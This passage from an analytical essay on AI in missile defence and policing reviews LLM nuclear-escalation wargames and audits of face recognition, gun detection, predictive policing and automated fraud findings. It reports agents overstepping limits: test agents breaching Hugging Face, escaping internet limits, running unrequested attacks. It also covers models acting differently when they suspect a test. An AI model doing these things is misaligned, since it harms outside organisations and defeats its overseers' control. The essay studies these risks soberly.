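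GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the models' age cannot explain the whole difference between the results. The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of it. The more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the gap in aggression, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, regardless of how many people died. The rules therefore rewarded escalation. Jensen's models gave advice once and had no opponent to beat.

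The models in Payne's game also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom was "unpredictable" and decided things "with bravado". Gemini later wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, which looks a lot like following the description it was given. Payne replies that each of the three models played both leaders and kept its own distinct style in either role. That is a fair point about the differences between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without an assigned personality or a reward for escalating. The models' failure to use the concessions available to them is more worrying. Conceding would have put a player at a disadvantage in the game, but real leaders face disadvantages for conceding too, and Khrushchev still removed his missiles from Cuba.

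### How easily the answer changes

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated much further in games with one. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six out of eight when there was. Its typical peak on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then on the 19th ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war.

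The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. His advice to test models under different time limits still seems right, because missile defence nearly always involves a deadline, and a model that looked cautious in a test with little time pressure might not be cautious in use. Payne's deadlines differed from those in missile defence, though. His deadline was the last turn of a game, when a losing player had nothing left to lose, and no model had to answer in seconds.

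A model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some occasions and a non-nuclear one on others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of prompts and Gemini for 13%. Part of the variation came from the method, since the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers fairly random. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

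The models also recommended nuclear action more often for some countries than for others. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the adviser worked for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. This difference may be bias, or it may reflect what the models had learned about real policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models.

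Changing the language caused larger swings. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game about a scarce resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, nobody could retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each model 30 times for every combination of three situations and four languages. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of runs in which they launched.

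| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing badly | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

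The Claude models and Gemini Pro were more cautious in Japanese. But Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese when it was already winning, so safety tests in English can miss both dangerous and cautious behaviour. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched most of the time in every language tested.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, in runs where Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. It had launched in 40% without any such instruction, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate, even though it was presumably doing so already. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned civilian deaths or moral duty. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of the bombings, although only one of 8,646 reasoning samples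 mentioned Hiroshima. Claude also translated the prompts, which could have affected the result for Claude, though less obviously for Gemini.

These launch rates shouldn't cause too much alarm. Launching was always the winning move, and Touchent called the exercise a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model's restraint could depend on a detail that no general would think of as an order, and this matters more for delegation than the launch rates do.

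### Turning escalation down

Small changes to a model's settings or prompt can also make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48%. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt. A summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write about balancing its aims against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28%, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57%.

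Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do undermine the idea that these models are warlike whatever their instructions. A commander who wants a model to show restraint should tell it to, an instruction the models in Rivera's study were not given.

The conclusion still goes further than the evidence. The study tested each change in only ten games with a single model. There were no nuclear strikes when the model wrote about de-escalation, but ten games without one are consistent with a strike in about one game in four. Escalation scores still rose during the games, though less steeply. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the less aggressive model might have been worse at defence. A missile defence system trained to avoid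 escalation could fail to shoot at a real missile. Anyone who can make a model less aggressive by adding 50 words can also make it more aggressive the same way.

Lowering the temperature would probably also reduce the disagreement between runs that Jensen found. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, which is useful for testing, but the repeated answer could just as well be a bad one.

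### People in the same crises

Most of these studies had no human players, so nobody knows how often officers would have launched in Payne's or Touchent's games. Two other studies do compare models with humans.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the president and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among Chinese militia crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis.

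The models and the experts agreed more than one might expect. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets, but no more willing to let it act fully automatically. Telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities made it more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list.

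The simulated teams were poor substitutes for real ones. Their members disagreed unnaturally little, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The human experts' judgement also looked questionable, because their choices did not detectably change with the AI weapon's accuracy or its crew's training. Both should surely matter to someone setting rules for an automatic weapon.

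Newer models do not appear to behave any more like people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four simulated crises. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, falling to 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choice about 17% to 33% of the time.

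The students and every model took more severe actions in the second round, so some of the escalation came from the scenarios. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, even as those choices became more severe. An officer who read only the explanation could misunderstand what the model was recommending.

### Whether a simulated choice predicts a real one

A crisis simulation leaves out much of what makes a crisis frightening, and it offers a short list of actions where a real government could stall, consult allies or telephone the other side. Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of scenarios. The models did so in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of the others, usually proposing to combine options or attach conditions. A multiple-choice test may therefore make a model look more decisive than it would be if it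 could write its own plan.

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which could bias the result in either direction. It might do things that it would not do to real people if it concludes that the targets aren't real, or behave better than usual if it concludes that someone is checking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) looked for both after a security incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Most of the models it examined questioned in a majority of runs whether the internet services they had reached were simulated. They often called a service real at one point and fake at another, and all but GPT-6 Astra called the services real more often than fake. The services were simulated, so the models could not reliably tell.

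Controlling a robot is closer to police work. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether models would carry out hazardous tasks with a simulated robot. Where their reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of cases that called for a single response, but only 6% of those in which they kept acting on new camera images. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. If other models behave similarly, simulations make robots look safer than they are. However, suspecting a test did not always prevent unsafe behaviour. In one episode, the model wrote that the right answer might be to refuse, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and carried out the pour.

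Even a perfectly realistic simulation would need many runs. Claude Sonnet's 0 launches in 30 runs in Japanese are consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. Showing with the same confidence that a model launches less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 independent runs without a launch, and changing the wording or the language would require a new set of runs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and states that no method exists to verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically in military use. That is true if "verify" means prove. Militaries accept many weapons without such proof, but they can usually rely on a record of use, which nobody can build up for nuclear crises.

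### Agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

Real incidents avoid some of these problems because the damage was real however the model interpreted its situation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it thought it had isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

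METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

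These agents were hacking because OpenAI had set them a hacking test, but they also attacked a company that had nothing to do with it. This makes the incident more relevant to weapons, which also have permission to attack some things and not others. The people responsible took a week after the attack ended to trace it to their own system, which is far too long for a human on the loop.

Anthropic has had a similar problem to OpenAI's. At the end of July, it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). The UK AI Security Institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next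 Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Part of this gap could reflect Astra's greater capability, since the figures count completed attacks and a weaker model might have tried and failed.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause most work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India (2026). Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

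The last case offers supporters of delegation some reassurance, because the company found the fault before release and gave up a valuable product. A military at war might be less willing to do that. It is also discouraging that OpenAI's planned successor to Astra still had the fault two months after the Hugging Face incident, when the company had strong reasons to fix it.

### From hacking agents to interceptors

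One lesson critics draw from these incidents is that copies of an AI model in command of weapons can fail together. When one human commander misjudges an aircraft, another may judge it differently, as the crew of the Sides did in 1988. Copies of a model share their training, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

Jensen's results complicate this a little, since the same model often gave different answers to the same question. A designer could use this variation by having five copies of the model vote. If each copy is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the same misleading radar track causes all five to err, the vote is as unreliable as a single copy and looks much more convincing. The two sensors with a shared fault had the same problem, and an enemy would look for tracks that mislead every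 copy.

An agent may also pursue its goal beyond its permitted scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their test worked. A missile-defence agent that behaved the same way might break into another country's radar network to get better data on an approaching missile. That country could reasonably take the intrusion as preparation for an attack. No such system is publicly known, so this scenario is speculative.

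Engineers can fairly point out that fire-control software is much narrower than a general agent because it only matches weapons to targets. Phalanx cannot send messages, write programs or break into a network, and it has no open-ended goal that doing so would serve. Engineers can also replay the same recorded tracks through conventional fire-control software and expect the same result each time. When Patriot killed friendly pilots, it had misclassified their aircraft, and nothing in the investigations suggests that it was pursuing another goal.

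For narrow software of this kind, the reply largely answers the worry about runaway goals. It does little about the risk of copies failing together, because software without goals can still make the same mistake everywhere at once. Every Patriot battery could have the same over-broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the Navy found the Gettysburg's IFF fault across its fleet.

It is also uncertain how narrow future systems will be. General Guetlein has not said publicly what kind of AI he wants for Golden Dome's fire control. A language model could be part of such a system without controlling a launcher. It might summarise warnings for a commander, or recommend switching to a more automatic mode because an attack looks likely. Recommending a switch is more like the simulations than like fire control, because it requires judging an opponent's intentions under a deadline. A model whose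 advice changes with the language used or with one added sentence should not be making that judgement, and an officer with 30 seconds to review the advice would struggle to notice anything odd.

Designers can keep most of the protection that narrow software gives by limiting what a system can access. An agent that can read warning data but has no connection to launchers or outside networks can give bad advice but can't act on it. This protection depends on the limits working, and OpenAI wrongly believed that its 1,200 agents were isolated.

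The engineers' reply is weaker for policing. A missile-defence computer deals with a few kinds of object that obey the laws of physics, while a patrol robot has to follow vague instructions, understand speech and handle situations that nobody programmed it to expect. A company building one would have a strong reason to use a general model, which is presumably why researchers already test such models on robots. An office agent with police powers could do harm without a robot. If told to find a suspect, it might search private accounts without a judge's permission. If every force in a country used the same agent, this might happen in thousands of cases before a court heard the first complaint. Police can usually wait, so they should make such an agent ask before each search.

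## The record of automated policing

Police and other public agencies have for years used software to identify suspects, look for weapons, direct patrols and penalise people. Court files, audits and a few field trials document the results, while missile defence mostly lacks such a record. The systems vary widely in how much they decide. A face search gives a detective a name to investigate, while an automated benefits system in Michigan issued fraud findings against people and took their money.

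### How a face search produces a suspect

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for other photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. If the operator sets a threshold, the software returns only the faces that score above it, if any. Without a threshold, it returns the closest faces in its collection, however weak the resemblance. Detectives with a picture of an unknown thief generally search without a threshold. If the thief's photograph isn't in the collection, everyone the software returns is innocent of the theft, even though the top match may look a lot like the thief.

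The US standards institute, NIST, tests face recognition programs on millions of photographs, and the best make very few mistakes when the pictures are good. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, or about 1 in 670. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, says its program came first in most parts of NIST's latest test, including a search among 12 million people, but its announcement gives no overall error rate.

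The risk to innocent people depends on how often the software returns somebody when the culprit is not on file, which the miss rate does not measure. NIST commonly sets the threshold so that this happens in about 3 searches per 1,000. At that rate, a police force that made 10,000 searches for people outside its files would get wrong names from about 30 of them. Without a threshold, every search would return a list of wrong names.

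Pictures from shop cameras are also usually worse than the police portraits in NIST's main tests. Even in those tests, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, programs often ranked the right person first but with a score no better than a false match might get, so a human had to decide whether the match was correct. Programs have improved since, but the human reviewers in the face-matching experiments were not very good at making that decision.

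In a separate 2019 study, NIST found that some facial recognition programs wrongly matched pairs of Black or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. The most accurate programs showed much smaller differences, so a suspect's risk of being wrongly matched depends partly on which program the police bought, a choice the suspect has no say in.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. State police ran a still from the security video, which the digital rights group EFF describes as blurry, through facial recognition software. An analyst sent back Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph as an investigative lead.

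A detective then put the photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate signed a warrant. Williams later sued, and ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises his claim that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, represented him.)

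In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that it was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false face match.

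An analyst, a detective, a witness and a magistrate could each have prevented Williams's arrest, so the process had what is usually called a human in the loop at every step. But all their evidence came from the same video. The lineup was not an independent check, because the software had returned Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness looking for the closest match was likely to choose him for the same reason. Two sensors with a shared fault pose the same problem. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, Wessler (2024) argues that warning police to investigate further can therefore make things worse if they respond with a lineup. Asking where Williams had been on the day the video was recorded would have been an easy and independent check.

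Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted new rules, which the ACLU of Michigan set out. Police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match plus a lineup that directly follows it. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they can hold the lineup. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which a face search helped to obtain a warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

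The rules address the right weakness, because they require evidence beyond the picture instead of asking people to look at it more carefully. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That source is a machine-written summary of a news report, and it does not give the number of crimes that went unsolved as a result.

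### Fifteen wrongful arrests, and 962 arrests in London

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon of Florida as the fifteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States based on a false facial recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

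Police in Jacksonville Beach got a warrant for Dillon's arrest using grainy surveillance pictures, a facial recognition match and a restaurant employee who picked him out of a lineup. He lived more than 300 miles away, and a search of number-plate records found no trace of his car near the crime. Detroit's rules would have barred both the lineup and the arrest. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* mentions another man who spent three months in jail after a false match and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

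The true number of wrongful arrests based on face matches is almost certainly higher than the fifteen known cases. MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer reported in The Washington Post in 2025 that 15 police departments had arrested people on a face match without any independent evidence, and police often do not tell defendants that they used the software. American police also rarely publish how many searches led them to the right person, so the known cases show how these wrongful arrests happen but cannot be used to estimate their rate.

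According to the annual report of London's Metropolitan Police on its live watchlist cameras, the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, roughly a thirtieth of the rate assumed earlier for an imaginary crowd. Even if only the alerts that led to an arrest are counted as correct, about 1 in 100 alerts was false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which deserves investigation, although ten cases are too few to say much about the cause.

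These are good results, and critics of facial recognition should take them seriously. But they exclude wanted people the software missed, because nobody can count those on a street. In a controlled test in 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that the force's software recognised about 89% of the people on its watchlist.

The London figures are still of little use for judging a search like the one for Williams. The Metropolitan Police compares the faces of people on the spot with photographs of a few thousand wanted people, mostly taken in custody, and an officer can ask a person's name. In the Williams case, a Detroit detective compared one bad picture with a huge collection of licence photographs and arrested Williams without first giving him a chance to explain himself.

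### The cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Software called Omnilert was searching the school's camera footage for guns. It estimated a 90% probability that Allen had one, according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

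Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated and reported that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag, according to a passage quoted in The Baltimore Banner. The company also blamed the way light fell on the bag.

Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the image and forwarded it at 7:04 p.m. to five people in the school system and ten in the county police. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that only the central safety office decides whether to call the police, and that principals receive alerts for their information.

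At 7:17 the school's principal reported the cancelled alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Classes were over, so the officer passed it to the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police ordered the four teenagers to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them.

The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone, which the inspector general found could lead a user to miss the cancellation. The students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode it. The suit, filed on 17 November 2026, also claims that the officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled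 on either claim. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reported that when officers looked at the picture afterwards, several thought the object looked more like a bag.

The school superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which is a fair description of events up to 7:06. The reviewers reached the right conclusion quickly. But the alarm had already gone to 15 people, and cancelling it depended on each of them noticing another message. By the time the alarm reached the precinct, a possible object in a photograph was being reported as a person with a weapon.

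If Omnilert had been able to send police by itself, they would have been on their way two minutes before anyone at the school system had ruled out a gun, which is a strong argument against delegating that decision. A little more automation would have helped elsewhere, though. The software could have marked the picture "cancelled" on every screen where it was open, or disabled the link.

The 90% score is also easy to misread. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and of the alerts they passed on over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some of the rest involved replica guns or objects worth checking, so they were not all false, contrary to the lawsuit's claim. An officer should still not have taken "90%" to mean that a dangerous person was probably there, because guns in schools are so rare that a real threat is unlikely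 even when the score is high. The students' lawyer says that the county has 12 false positives a day, which across its 165 schools would be about one per school every two weeks.

Setting the software to alert less often raises the risk that it will miss a real gun. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and missed the attacker's handgun. That claim is also unproven.

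Allen's family suspects racism. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which does not consider race. But Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which an audit of the software cannot show.

### Patrols that confirm the forecast

Predictive policing software usually divides a city into small squares and lists the ones where it predicts crime during each shift. Officers still choose whom to stop, but the software influences where they look, and police record more crime where they look more.

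Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red in district A and black in district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random and patrol the district of that colour. They then put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol came across a crime. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

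Suppose that crime is equally common in districts A and B, and that a patrol in either district finds a crime on half its days. Because of past patrols, the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. Over 100 days, A gets about 60 patrols, which find 30 crimes, and B gets about 40, which find 20. Adding a ball for each crime found brings the totals to 90 and 60. A still has 60% of the balls, so it will keep getting about 60% of the patrols. Chance moves the share up or down in any one run, but nothing in the process pulls it towards the correct 50%, and each year's data seem to confirm the forecast.

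Now suppose that A really has twice as much crime as B, and a patrol finds a crime on 60% of days in A and 30% in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend two-thirds of their time in A. The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. The table shows the model's average course, with the shares updated every 100 days.

| Days | A's share of patrols | A's share with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
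| 100 | 55% | 53% |
| 500 | 67% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 66% |

District A's share of the urn reaches two-thirds and keeps climbing, and Ensign and colleagues show that it goes to 100% in the long run. The model counts A's extra crime twice, because there is more of it and more police are there to find it. Their correction discards some discoveries from the heavily patrolled district. A discovery in A adds a ball with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and a discovery in B adds one with a probability equal to A's share. A's share then settles at two-thirds.

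Real programs mostly use victims' reports of crimes such as burglary, which do not depend on a patrol being nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it if the data also include what patrols find. There is less field evidence of worsening racial bias than the model might suggest. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Two of the three had co-founded PredPol, which sold the software. The analysts may also have had the same bias as the records, in which case comparing the software with them would not reveal it.

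### Whether the forecasts are any good

Sankin and Mattu of the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted kind, a success rate below 0.5%. A police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the software, so deterrence by police patrols does not explain the low rate.

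This low figure needs to be compared with chance. A city of about six square miles contains roughly 670 squares with sides of 500 feet. If residents reported 500 relevant crimes over the ten months, and each prediction covered one of two shifts a day, a random prediction would be right about 0.13% of the time. Software that was right 0.4% of the time would therefore be about three times better than chance, but still nearly useless to an officer, who would go to more than 200 places before finding one predicted crime.

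*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe et al., 2021) tested whether forecasts of where crime will happen help police reduce it. The study randomly assigned 20 police districts to different approaches. In some districts, officers only learned which squares on the map the forecast had flagged. In others, a marked or unmarked car patrolled those squares, and the remaining districts carried on as usual. Property crime was 31% lower than expected in the squares patrolled by marked cars, while the other approaches made no meaningful difference. The squares were so small and had so few crimes that the researchers could not rule out chance, and they doubted that the effect was large enough to change crime across a district.

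The trial also compared extra attention to predicted squares with ordinary patrols, so any benefit may have come partly from the presence of a marked car rather than from the predictions. Sending marked cars to places officers already know are troublesome might work just as well.

Forecasts about individuals have a worse record. To prevent shootings, Chicago police compiled a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in one. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that people on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspect that officers used the list for leads when investigating shootings.

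As of 2026, police and governments seem to have lost interest in the old brands of predictive policing more than in the idea. Los Angeles and Chicago dropped their best-known programs around 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. But SoundThinking, which makes a widely used gunshot detector, took over parts of Geolitica and sells software that directs patrols. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces in Britain had used some kind of predictive system, and the British government plans a national crime-forecasting map by 2030.

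### Guilty by computer in Michigan

The closest thing to fully automated law enforcement was run by Michigan's unemployment agency, not the police. In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. By August 2015 the agency had used it to accuse about 40,000 people with no official deciding their cases.

MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what their employers reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, or if the answers fitted its rules for fraud, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud and demanded repayment. It sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, which made it look as if the worker had earned wages in weeks without work.

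The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment and interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe more than $5,000. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt. Many first heard of the accusation when the state took their refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings made by its MiDAS computer system. Charette reported the results in a 2018 IEEE Spectrum article, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone, about 34,000 (85%) were wrong. An earlier review of some 22,000 of these cases had found an error rate of 93%.

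The state stopped the automatic findings and refunded about $21 million. Claimants spent years in court over compensation until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The state then settled for $20 million. Divided among everyone who was automatically accused, that would be about $500 each, but only some of them qualified.

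Australia made a similar mistake with its Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared benefit payments with annual tax records and averaged each person's income over the year. For example, a woman might have earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits. Averaging would make it appear that she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including when she had no work, and the system would send her a debt notice unless she could prove otherwise.

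Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission called it "crude and cruel" in 2023, and the government has agreed to refunds, cancelled debts and compensation worth more than 2 billion Australian dollars. Before automation, officials examined about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, and at its height the scheme started that many reviews in a week. An official who misunderstood income averaging would have harmed only the people whose files they handled, but the automated scheme repeated the error across hundreds of thousands of people.

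Both schemes were administrative enforcement rather than street policing, so no weapons were involved and the state could at least refund the money. They are still the closest evidence on full delegation, because the system identified an offence, decided who was responsible, set the penalty and started to collect it. Police robots have done none of this. The failures are more worrying for policing, where there would be less time to intervene, because officials had months to notice them and did not.

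Automatic penalties can also work. Wilson and colleagues (2010) reviewed 35 studies of speed cameras and found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44% near the cameras. A speed camera measures one physical quantity, and the car's owner receives a photograph they can dispute. MiDAS, by contrast, inferred dishonesty from a mismatch between two forms, which an employer's typing error could produce. A speed camera in Baltimore once ticketed a car that was standing still, but the video made the mistake obvious.

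### How people would have done

Almost none of these audits and case reports can show whether officers would have made fewer mistakes without the software. Police arrested the wrong people long before facial recognition, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about two-thirds of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. Without a face search, a detective might have left the watch theft unsolved or arrested someone else on weaker evidence.

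MiDAS allows a rare comparison between fraud findings made by the computer alone and those in which officials had some part. The review found that 44% of the 22,589 findings involving officials were wrong. That is about half the error rate of the computer-only findings, which suggests that human involvement helped, but it is still very high for a process with people in it. The comparison is rough because cases were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the officials were mostly reviewing accusations that the same computer had started.

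Software has sometimes outperformed people in direct tests. Mohler and colleagues (2015) ran field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, in which PredPol's method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software reduced crime by about 7%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Plainfield, where nobody tested how well an experienced sergeant would have predicted crime.

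Stops by human officers can be as poorly targeted as a gun detector's alerts. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied New York police stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon and calculated that, in more than 40% of them, the chance of finding one was below 1%. A similarly small share of Baltimore County's alerts needed police. But the New York officers had already stopped the person, whereas an official could cancel an Omnilert alert without anyone on camera knowing.

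It is hard to compare software with human officers fairly because police usually learn the truth only about people they act on. If the software clears a man and officers let him go, nobody finds out that he was carrying a gun. Michigan's review reopened findings of fraud but did not look for fraud that MiDAS had missed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem when they studied New York bail decisions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They used the fact that some judges release more people than others, and estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more of them. This result comes from a simulation of decisions by judges, who have a case file and some time to consider it, so it may not apply to police officers who must decide quickly with little information.

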